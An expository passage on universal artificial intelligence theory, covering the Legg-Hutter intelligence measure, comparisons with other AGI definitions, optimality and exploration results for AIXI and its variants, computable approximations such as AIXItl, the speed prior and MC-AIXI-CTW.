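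Legg and Hutter deliberately left computational resources out of the measure. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. And if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They treat intelligence per unit of computation as a separate quantity, and an important one for AI research.

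The rat example is convincing about size, but less so about time. A driver who needs an hour to recognise a pedestrian is a bad driver, however good the eventual decision. The framework can represent this if a missed deadline counts as doing nothing, so that a slow machine loses reward. But the score would then describe a particular machine running at a particular speed, and we could infer nothing about any machine that could exist from AIXI's first place. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) raises the possibility of restating the definition with the Speed Prior, which gives less weight to whatever takes long to compute. The environments would then take less computation to run, but the measure would still not penalise the agent for its own computation.

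### Skill and how an agent came by it

Chollet's main complaint about AI testing is that developers can produce skill at any known task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI trained a system to play the video game Dota 2 on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

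He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the test departs from that experience. In his formal version, the system produces a separate program for each task during a training phase, and the test measures how well that program handles new situations. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

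The universal measure includes part of this. Rewards count from the first cycle, so slow learners lose points. The learner missed 0.1 in environment A because it first had to find out the rule. Legg and Hutter therefore say that the score tests how quickly an agent learns from data, even though it ignores computation. The measure also covers infinitely many environments, so developers cannot prepare for each one separately as they can for a known benchmark.

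But the measure does not account for what the agent knew at the start. Someone who knew the three toy environments could build an agent that needs only a few presses to tell them apart and already knows what to do in each. It would score close to the maximum of 0.195 while learning very little. The same is possible under the full measure. If the sets of actions and percepts are finite, a finite table of AIXI's early moves can score arbitrarily close to AIXI, because the environments and cycles it omits add so little to the sum. Nobody could compute the table, but by the definition it would be almost as intelligent as AIXI.

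The universal measure concerns what an agent can do from now on, regardless of where its abilities came from, while Chollet's definition concerns how well a system would cope with tasks its makers did not foresee. Chollet's is the safer guide on any finite test, because a high score may only reflect preparation for that test.

### A list of human abilities

Another approach is to start from human beings. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistics on intelligence tests. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories,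 retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 per cent of the score, and a score of 100 per cent means AGI.

On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 from 2025 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Anyone can check these scores by giving a model the tasks, but it is impossible to calculate $\Upsilon$ for GPT-5. The list also shows where a model falls short, while $\Upsilon$ combines its performance in all environments into a single number.

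The main disadvantage is that people and machines can pass the same test for different reasons. A person who does well on an intelligence test can usually do many other things. Legg and Hutter warned in 2007 that a machine might be a collection of special programs for typical test questions, and almost useless for anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that a fixed list of abilities prevents a system from passing on a favourable selection of them, but that a test can cover ten areas without requiring skills to transfer to new conditions. Chollet would also leave out reading and writing, because they are learned.

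*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises plain averages because they allow strength in one area to hide a complete lack of ability in another. A model could score 90 per cent without being able to store any new memories. The universal measure has the same weakness because it is also a weighted sum, so an agent that fails in one environment loses only that environment's weight from its score.

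The two scales also end at different points. The human list stops at 100 per cent, so it cannot rank systems that have mastered every item. Hendrycks and colleagues intended this, since they wanted to define human-level AI and not a superhuman combination of everyone's expertise. The universal measure continues up to AIXI but does not mark the human level.

### The top of Google DeepMind's scale

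*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, covers the range that the human list leaves out. It places three points on a continuum of intelligence. AGI performs about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The end of the continuum is universal AI, the agent with the highest possible $\Upsilon$.

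The report describes its use of the score as "not literal". Because the measure is continuous, the report can discuss the route from AGI to ASI without setting an exact threshold for either. But it defines both points by human performance, because nobody knows the $\Upsilon$ of a median person or a team of experts. The measure therefore provides an upper limit and a direction of progress, but not the distances between points along the way. Its single score also hides differences between tasks, and the report predicts that the abilities of real systems will remain uneven compared with those of humans.

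The measure places agents on a continuum, and nothing in its definition makes the human level a natural stopping point. Whether machines will go far beyond that level, and how quickly, depends on computing power, data and algorithms, which the formula does not include.

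## What AIXI is proved to achieve, and how the language can undo it

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence score by construction, but a high average score over all computable environments does not guarantee success in the particular environment an agent faces. Solomonoff's predictor has such a guarantee, because its total expected error is finite for every computable source. Researchers looking for a similar theorem about AIXI have proposed several definitions of "optimal", and AIXI satisfies only some of them.

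### Five senses of "optimal"

In these definitions, a policy's value is the discount-weighted average of its future rewards, which lies between 0 and 1. Its *shortfall* is the best value achievable from the current history minus the policy's value.

| Sense | Requirement | Does AIXI satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | The highest average value under the agent's own prior | Yes, by definition |
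| Pareto optimal | No other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one | Yes |
| Self-optimising | The shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment of a class, whatever the history | Not for all computable environments |
| Weakly asymptotically optimal | The shortfall, averaged over the time so far, shrinks to zero in every environment | No |
| Strongly asymptotically optimal | The shortfall itself shrinks to zero in every environment | No |

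Hutter proved in 2002 that if some policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, then so is the Bayes-optimal agent whose mixture covers that class. Classes with such a policy include *bandits*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with fixed odds, and *ergodic* Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always return to any state it has left. For the ergodic processes, the agent's horizon must also grow without limit. Hutter also showed that no universal agent, including AIXI, can be self-optimising in general.

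### A trap that the agent never tests

In the earlier two-environment example, a safe action always gave a reward of 0.5. A risky action gave a reward of 1 in environment A, which had weight 0.4, and 0 in environment B, which had weight 0.6. Now suppose the risky action is a trap in B, so once the agent has taken it, every later reward is 0 whatever the agent does.

The risky action is now worth 0.4 per cycle, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. Over 1,000 cycles the expected totals are 400 and 500, so a longer life no longer makes the risk worthwhile. Waiting does not help either, because safe actions leave the weights unchanged. The agent therefore always plays safe. If it is in A, it earns 0.5 in every cycle when it could have earned 1.

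No policy can be self-optimising for this pair of environments. After a million safe actions, the history is the same in both, but the best next action is the risky one in A and the safe one in B. No policy can guarantee low *regret* either, which is the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the beginning. An agent loses 0.5 per cycle in A if it never takes the risky action, and 0.5 per cycle in B if it does. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes more generally that where traps exist, no agent can guarantee that its average regret per cycle shrinks to zero.

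A Bayesian agent may also stop exploring even when a failed attempt loses very little reward. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action at the start, and sticking with it if it gives 1, has a value of 0.5875, so the attempt is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never makes one, even if the action would give 1 from step 101 on.

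Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by proving that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. His result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

While AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, but its estimates for other actions need not converge. In the trap example, it correctly expects 0.5 from playing safe, but in A it never corrects its estimate of 0.4 for the risky action.

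### A prior that freezes the agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned the trap into a general construction. Choose any policy $\pi$ that a program can compute, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$. At the first deviation, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. Their new mixture is

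$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

It still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so it meets the definition of a universal mixture.

If an agent uses $\xi'$ and has followed $\pi$ so far, both parts of the mixture gave the same probability to everything it has observed, so their relative weights are unchanged. After rescaling, $\nu$ has weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ has weight $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating from $\pi$ earns 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so its value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. The two parts agree on the value of continuing with $\pi$. As long as that value exceeds $\varepsilon$, the next action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one.

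With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99 per cent certain that any deviation leads to ruin, so it follows $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 1 per cent of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and $\pi$ gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior copies $\pi$ and does worse than random guessing. In a bandit problem, it can stay forever on any machine that gives some reward. The prior fails to hold the agent to $\pi$ only if the agent cares about nothing beyond its next reward.

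The dogmatic machine is close to an ordinary one by the usual measure, which is the length of the interpreter it needs to run the ordinary machine's programs. Leike and Hutter calculate this length as about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ bits, or 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Under the invariance theorem, a predictor using the dogmatic machine would incur at most about 7 extra bits of log loss over all time. AIXI has no similar guarantee for its reward. It can lose almost all of it, because it would have to deviate to discover that the threat is false.

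A defender can fairly reply that nobody would choose this machine by accident, because it has to contain the definition of $\pi$. The theorem removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that AIXI is dogmatic in an ordinary programming language. One could also require a machine with short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but, as Leike and Hutter note, someone then has to choose the reference machine. In the trap example, though, a weight of 0.6 on the wrong environment was enough to stop the agent from exploring, even without a contrived machine.

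Leike and Hutter also built an *indifference prior* for an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. Their machine reads $m$ random bits at the start of every program and uses them to scramble the agent's first $m$ actions. Averaging over those bits makes the percept probabilities independent of the actions, so every policy is optimal. This machine is easier to dismiss as unnatural, because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime exceeds $m$ cycles.

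### Every policy is Pareto optimal

AIXI's Pareto optimality does not distinguish it from other agents, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose another policy did at least as well as a given policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must first choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent chooses the same action as $\pi$, and 0 forever otherwise. In this environment $\pi$ does better than the other policy, which contradicts the assumption.

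The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program needs only a finite list of percepts and one action. An agent that does nothing is therefore Pareto optimal too.

### The intelligence score depends on the machine

AIXI therefore has the best average under its own prior, but that average depends on the prior's weights. In the earlier toy example, the specialist overtook the learner when environment B's program grew from 4 bits to 8, although neither agent had changed.

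Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of machine can move an agent's score on the full measure almost from one end of the scale to the other. A computable policy can score close to the minimum by storing the first moves of a reward-minimising agent. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy this policy, so an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure defined by another.

One can also keep AIXI as it is and change the measure. If 99 per cent of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some universal mixture gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

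Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Comparisons between agents still have a definite meaning if they all use the same machine, but the most intelligent agent is then only the one best suited to that machine's weights.

### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter trace these failures to a lack of exploration. A Bayesian agent that discounts the future starts to exploit its beliefs before it has tested them, so its prior's biases persist. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates is best. Lattimore and Hutter proved a limit on what any *deterministic* policy, one that never chooses at random, can achieve this way.

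In their proof, an agent can press up for a reward of 1/2 or down for a reward of 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must stop making long runs of down after some time $T$, because its value falls at the start of every such run. A second environment is identical until $T$, but after that a long enough run of down unlocks a reward of 1 for every later press of down. With a discount factor of 0.99, a run of 29 presses is enough. The policy never makes that run, so it keeps pressing up for 1/2, while a policy that always presses down has a value of about 3/4. As Kim and Lee note, this means that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee that its shortfall eventually stays below 1/4.

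A random policy can avoid this limit. Suppose it starts a long run of down actions at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. The expected loss at each step shrinks towards zero, but the probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the policy starts infinitely many such runs.

Lattimore and Hutter used this idea to build a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for all deterministic computable environments with geometric discounting. The agent lists the environments and normally acts on the first one that fits its history. At step $k$, with probability $1/k$, it starts a burst of $\log k$ random actions. The bursts must get longer because some rewards appear only after a long series of correct actions. In its first million steps, the agent makes about 14 bursts, totaling roughly 100 random actions. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that if the weight on the reward in cycle $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$,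 so that the horizon grows with the agent's age, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

*Thompson sampling* is another way to add randomness. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment over some interval, and then draws again. The true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent keeps drawing it and testing the policy that is optimal for it. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the agent's expected shortfall shrinks to zero. Average regret per cycle also shrinks to zero if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes.

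In the trap example, a Thompson sampler draws A with probability 0.4 in each interval until it tries the risky action, which takes 2.5 intervals on average. In A, the action leads it to the better reward, which AIXI never finds. In B, the action puts it in the trap, and its chance of avoiding this for ten intervals is 0.6 per cent. The sampler still counts as asymptotically optimal, because the criterion compares its future reward with the best that any policy could earn from its current situation, and no policy can earn more than 0 inside the trap.

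Other agents explore more selectively. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) covers agents that act on favourable hypotheses until the evidence rules them out, in finite classes of environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn about which environment it is in. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded. In 2015, Leike and Hutter had listed this as impossible, citing the limit that applies only to deterministic policies.

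### Self-AIXI: predicting one's own actions

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023 as a way to avoid AIXI's enormous search over future plans. It keeps AIXI's mixture of environments $\xi$ and adds a mixture of policies $\zeta$ as a model of itself. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes how the agent updates the policies' weights according to how well each one predicted its actions. It then chooses

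$$a=\arg\max_{a}Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward of taking action $a$ now and afterwards behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's own formula instead assumes optimal behaviour afterwards.

This can perpetuate a bad habit. In the earlier box example, the left button gives an average reward of 0.6, while the right button gives nothing the first time and 1 afterwards. An agent that expects to keep pressing the left button has no reason to press the right one now, so it presses left and confirms its expectation. One accidental press of the right button would end the habit.

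*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) criticises the original optimality results for assuming that the agent's own policy is in its mixture of policies without constructing such a mixture. It constructs one using *reflective oracles*, idealised devices that answer questions about programs that can use the device. Kim and Lee removed another assumption by making Self-AIXI take random actions at a fixed rate, and proved that its shortfall then eventually stays below a limit that depends on this rate.

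### AIQI: predicting returns without a world model

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, predicts the total future reward, or *return*, of each action directly. It works in four steps:

1. **Compute returns.** The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of the next $H$ rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$.
2. **Add past returns to the history.** A return is known only once all $H$ rewards have arrived, so AIQI inserts one return every $N$ steps, with $N$ at least $H$. It keeps $N$ predictors that insert returns at different positions, and uses the one whose next return is due at the present step.
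3. **Predict.** For each possible action, a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors gives a probability to every possible return. The average is the action's estimated value.
4. **Act.** AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

The main theorem states that for any tolerance $\varepsilon>0$, suitable settings ensure with probability 1 that AIQI's shortfall eventually stays within $\varepsilon$. For a discount factor $\gamma$, it is enough that

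$$\tau\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad M\ge\frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},\qquad \gamma^{H}\le\frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10},\qquad N\ge H+\log_\gamma\frac{\varepsilon}{5}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, AIQI may act randomly at most once in 1,000 steps on average. It needs at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps and a period of 104.

The proof shows that AIQI's estimates converge to the true values of its actions, given how it will behave later. AIQI therefore nearly always chooses the best action given its own later behaviour. Since this is also true at the later steps, the remaining errors add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The proof needs the random actions because they give every short series of actions some chance of occurring. Without them, the predictor could remain wrong about an alternative that AIQI never tries.

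The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's mixture must contain the true probabilities of the returns that its own policy produces. This condition is circular because the policy depends on the mixture, but Kim and Lee show that reflective oracles can satisfy it. Their proof also requires a discount that is geometric or shrinks faster, which keeps the horizon bounded.

AIQI can fail if it learns from another agent's history. In a task with several steps, for example, an agent might get a reward of 1 if it chooses action 1 every time, 0 if it starts with action 1 but later switches, and 0.3 if it starts with any other action. If the recorded agent kept choosing action 1 in only 15 per cent of the cases where it started with it, AIQI values starting with action 1 at 0.15, which is less than 0.3, and avoids it. AIXI could work out from a model of the task that it should repeat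 action 1.

### The price of trying everything

These repairs make the agent test actions that AIXI would not try, and some of those actions may be fatal. Cohen and colleagues assumed that no series of actions in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, they proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes any given event or permanently loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or, in their term, "incapacitated". The result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is almost the same, but the opportunity to cause the event may only become rare.

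The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything over and over. Suppose it would try some dangerous course of action only ten times. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but gives the maximum reward for ever after an eleventh attempt. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must therefore try again, and the same argument applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7 per cent.

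AIQI is only approximately optimal, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but its random actions have the same effect. In the trap example with $\tau=0.001$, AIQI takes the risky action at random about once in 2,000 steps, even if it otherwise always chooses the safe one. Its chance of avoiding the trap for 10,000 steps is under 1 per cent.

AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal therefore looks less like a defect. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

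One proposed agent, called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be human. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's choice, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. These results require a bounded horizon, a prior that includes the mentor's true policy, and a mentor who can be trusted not to cause a disaster. Mentee is not guaranteed to do better than the mentor. A mentor who always played safe in the trap example would never show Mentee what the risky action does, and Mentee could earn 0.5 for ever in environment A without violating the guarantee.

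## Computable versions of the agent and of the measure

No finite calculation can produce AIXI's actions or an agent's universal intelligence score. But incomputability comes in degrees, and an ordinary computer can approximate some versions of the theory more closely than others.

### Degrees of incomputability

Logicians sort problems into the levels of the *arithmetical hierarchy*. A computer can solve the problems on level 1. Level 2 contains the limit-computable problems, for which a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer. Each further level requires an imaginary device that answers halting questions about the level below. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter argue that a useful ideal agent must be on level 2 or lower, because no ordinary computer can approximate anything higher.

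Solomonoff's predictions meet this standard, and so do the rescaled ones he preferred. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that a third version, which excludes every program that eventually stops printing, can fail to meet it. For example, a program might print a 0 whenever it finds another pair of primes that differ by 2. Its output is endless only if there are infinitely many such pairs, and no amount of running the program can confirm either answer. Halting is an easier question, because if a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm that.

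AIXI is not computable on any universal machine. Suppose a program could calculate its actions. Another program could then use it to run an adversarial environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent takes the calculated actions, and reward 1 in every cycle after the first deviation. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, so its expected reward would shrink towards 0. But the adversarial environment starts with some positive weight $w$ in the mixture, and its weight never falls below $w$ because it keeps predicting correctly. The expected reward from deviating is therefore always at least $w$. Once AIXI expected less than $w$ from the calculated actions, it would deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program calculates its actions correctly.

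Ties between actions raise the level further. If two actions both have a value of exactly 0.5, a program can keep improving its estimates of both without ever confirming that they are equal. An agent that accepts any action within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem, and it can let $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero over time.

With an infinite horizon, Hutter's original definition counts only the rewards in histories that continue for ever. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues for ever with no further reward. Under the original definition, the agent chooses the second button. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward the agent receives, so it chooses the first. Their change also lowers the level of incomputability by one.

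| Agent | Exactly the best action | Within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, original definition | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| AIXI, infinite horizon, every reward counted | Level 3 | Level 2 |

Leike and Hutter proved that these levels are sufficient. A nearly optimal AIXI is therefore limit-computable, even with an infinite horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a limit-computable agent that explores enough to be weakly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI is not. Neither result establishes how long the guesses take to settle. Hutter calls the convergence extremely slow and of no direct practical use.

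### AIXItl: the best of all short, fast programs

Hutter's first report on the theory, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, included a computable version of the agent called AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per cycle.

Hutter rejected the obvious way to use these limits, which is to restrict AIXI's mixture to short, fast environments and plan as before. The resulting agent is guaranteed to outperform only agents that plan by searching every line of play. A chess program that plans this way in a reasonable time plays very badly. Good programs instead take shortcuts and reuse earlier calculations.

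AIXItl therefore searches through programs that choose actions. It cannot calculate how good each one is, so every program must state, along with its action, how much future reward it expects. A bad program could win by boasting. To prevent this, AIXItl admits only programs that provably never claim more than their true value under the universal mixture. It works as follows:

1. Check every string of $l_P$ bits to see whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates its value. Keep the programs that have such proofs and are at most $l$ bits long.
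2. In each cycle, run all these programs on the history so far. If one takes more than $t$ steps, stop it and set its claim to 0.
3. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

Each cycle takes on the order of $2^l\,t$ steps. With $t$ at a billion steps and $l$ at 100 bits, this is about $1.3\times10^{39}$ steps for one action. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would need about 40 trillion years. Reducing $l$ to 40 bits would cut the time to 18 minutes, but 40 bits stores only five characters of text. For programs of one kilobyte, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{2408}$.

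Checking the proofs before the first cycle takes on the order of $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ steps, or about $10^{307}$ for proofs of 1,000 bits. Hutter expects this to be far more steps than any reasonable number of cycles would take, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program.

Hutter proved that AIXItl always claims at least as much reward as any admissible program within the limits. The guarantee covers only claimed reward, so a program that acts very well but has a low provable value will lose to a mediocre one with a higher provable value. AIXItl may also switch programs in the middle of a plan. Hutter compared this to taking over another player's chess game, which is usually harder than starting a new one. He concluded that AIXItl could be used directly only for toy problems, at best, and that removing the factor $2^l$ without losing universality would be very difficult.

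### Levin search and the speed prior

AIXItl treats all programs within its time limit alike. *Levin search*, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, takes running time into account more gradually. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a factor of a large number. It runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of the computing time. If that program finds a solution in $t$ steps, the search finishes after about $2^l\,t$ steps.

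For example, a 10-bit program might solve a problem in ten million steps and a 20-bit program in a thousand. The search would need about 10 billion steps to finish through the first program but only about 1 billion through the second, so it finds the answer through the second. The corresponding measure of complexity, $Kt$, is the smallest value of $l+\log_2 t$ over all programs that produce the object. The two programs score 33.3 and 30.0. The 10-bit program would score lower under Kolmogorov complexity, which does not count running time. Levin search does not directly give an agent its actions, because an agent cannot quickly check whether an action is the best one.

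Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the same idea to prediction in 2002 with the *speed prior*. In a later variant by Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter, each program that prints $x$ contributes

$$\frac{2^{-l(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes to do so. In the example, the longer program now has about ten times the weight of the shorter one. Under Solomonoff's prior, it would have about a thousandth.

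Dividing each program's weight by its running time makes the prior computable. The weights $2^{-l(p)}$ add up to at most 1, so all the programs that need more than a million steps together contribute at most one millionth. Running every program for a million steps therefore gives an estimate within one millionth of the true value. No such error bound can be computed for $M$.

Putnam's argument implies that the speed prior must fail on some computable sequences. Filan and colleagues proved in 2016 that their version still predicts well when an algorithm can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. Their method for computing the predictor is much slower, taking doubly exponential time, so penalizing computation time makes universal prediction computable but not practical.

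### MC-AIXI-CTW: a model that fits in memory

The first practical approximation of AIXI gave up universality. In *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) kept AIXI's division into a mixture and a planner but replaced both with fast algorithms. The longer paper, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, describes an improved version of the agent. The agent is called MC-AIXI-CTW because it plans with *Monte Carlo tree search* and learns with *context tree weighting*.

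The hypotheses are *suffix trees*, which predict the next bit from the last few bits. For example, a tree might make one prediction if the last bit was 1 and, if it was 0, look one bit further back before predicting. Every branch ends in a leaf, which counts the bits that have followed its context. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the leaf's probability for another 1 is

$$\frac{b+1/2}{a+b+1}$$

There are 26 trees that look back at most three bits, 677 for four bits and 458,330 for five. The agent often uses contexts of 96 bits, so it cannot go through the trees one by one. Context tree weighting calculates the exact weighted average over all of them in time proportional to the length of the context. It works upwards from the longest contexts with the rule

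$$P_w(n)=\tfrac12\,P(n)+\tfrac12\,P_w(0n)\,P_w(1n)$$

Here $P(n)$ is the probability of the bits that followed context $n$, computed from the counts for that context, and $0n$ and $1n$ are the two contexts that extend $n$ one bit further back. Half of the weight goes to stopping at $n$ and half to looking further back. At the longest contexts, $P_w$ equals $P$.

An example with one bit of context shows how this learns. Suppose the data are 10101010, preceded by a 0. A tree that ignores context assigns these data a probability of 0.0011, since they contain four ones and four zeros. A tree that uses the previous bit assigns them 0.0748, because a 1 follows every 0 and a 0 follows every 1. Both trees started with weight 1/2, so the second now has 98.6 per cent of the weight. It gives a probability of 0.9 that the next bit is 1, the first tree gives 0.5, and the mixture gives 0.894.

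The weights follow Occam's razor, since a tree that takes $k$ bits to describe gets weight $2^{-k}$. But a source can have a short program without having a small tree. The digits of π look random when modelled with any suffix tree, as does any other pattern that requires arithmetic.

The agent turns the predictor into a model of an environment by writing its actions, observations and rewards as bits. Action bits become part of the context, but the model does not predict them. The improved version uses a separate mixture of trees for each bit of the percept. The average squared error per cycle shrinks to zero if the probabilities of the next percept depend only on a limited number of past cycles and the trees look back far enough.

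### Planning by sampling futures

An exact search over possible futures would take too long even with this simpler model. In the game Pacman, the agent has four actions and 65,536 possible observations, so looking four moves ahead gives about $5\times10^{21}$ paths, before counting different rewards.

Monte Carlo tree search samples a few of these paths and concentrates on promising ones. Each simulation follows the existing tree of imagined futures to its edge, adds a new node there and plays random moves until the horizon. It then uses the total reward to update the average of every node it passed through. At each decision in the tree, it chooses the action with the highest

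$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the action's average reward so far, scaled by the remaining horizon $m$ and the range of possible rewards from $\alpha$ to $\beta$. In the second term, $T(h)$ counts visits to the decision, $T(ha)$ counts how often the search tried this action there, and the constant $C$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions.

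If one action has a scaled average of 0.6 after 90 tries and another has 0.5 after 10, then with $C=1$ their scores are 0.83 and 1.18. The search tries the second action next because its estimate is less certain. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the values an exact search would give.

During each simulation, the agent updates its model on the imagined percepts, then reverses the updates afterwards. Its planning can therefore account for what it would learn, so it can choose an action for the information it would bring, as AIXI does. But the planning only accounts for benefits that arrive within its horizon, which was at most 12 cycles. The designers therefore also made the agent act at random, nearly always at first and then less often. In Pacman, more than a third of its actions were still random after 100,000 moves.

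### From a four-cell maze to Pacman

The designers tested the agent on nine small tasks. In the one-dimensional maze, it moves left or right among four cells that all look the same. In Tiger, it can listen for a tiger behind one of two doors or open a door. It also plays tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moves at random, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards.

The table gives the number of possible observations and the agent's planning horizon. It also shows how many past cycles fit into the context, which follows from the number of bits per cycle.

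| Task | Actions | Observations | Past cycles in context | Cycles planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 2 | 1 | 10.7 | 10 |
| Cheese maze | 4 | 16 | 8.7 | 8 |
| Tiger | 3 | 3 | 8.7 | 5 |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 3 | 7.4 | 4 |
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 1 | 24 | 12 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 19,683 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 3 | 3 | 5.3 | 4 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 6 | 5.3 | 2 |
| Pacman | 4 | 65,536 | 3.7 | 4 |

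The agent starts without knowing the rules of any of these tasks. In Tiger, listening gives a reward of −1 and is right 85 per cent of the time. Opening the correct door gives 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After the agent listens once, opening the more promising door has an expected reward of −6.5. If it hears the same answer twice, it can be 97 per cent sure of the correct door, and the expected reward for opening it rises to 6.7. To do well, the agent must learn how reliable its hearing is and plan to listen at least twice before opening a door.

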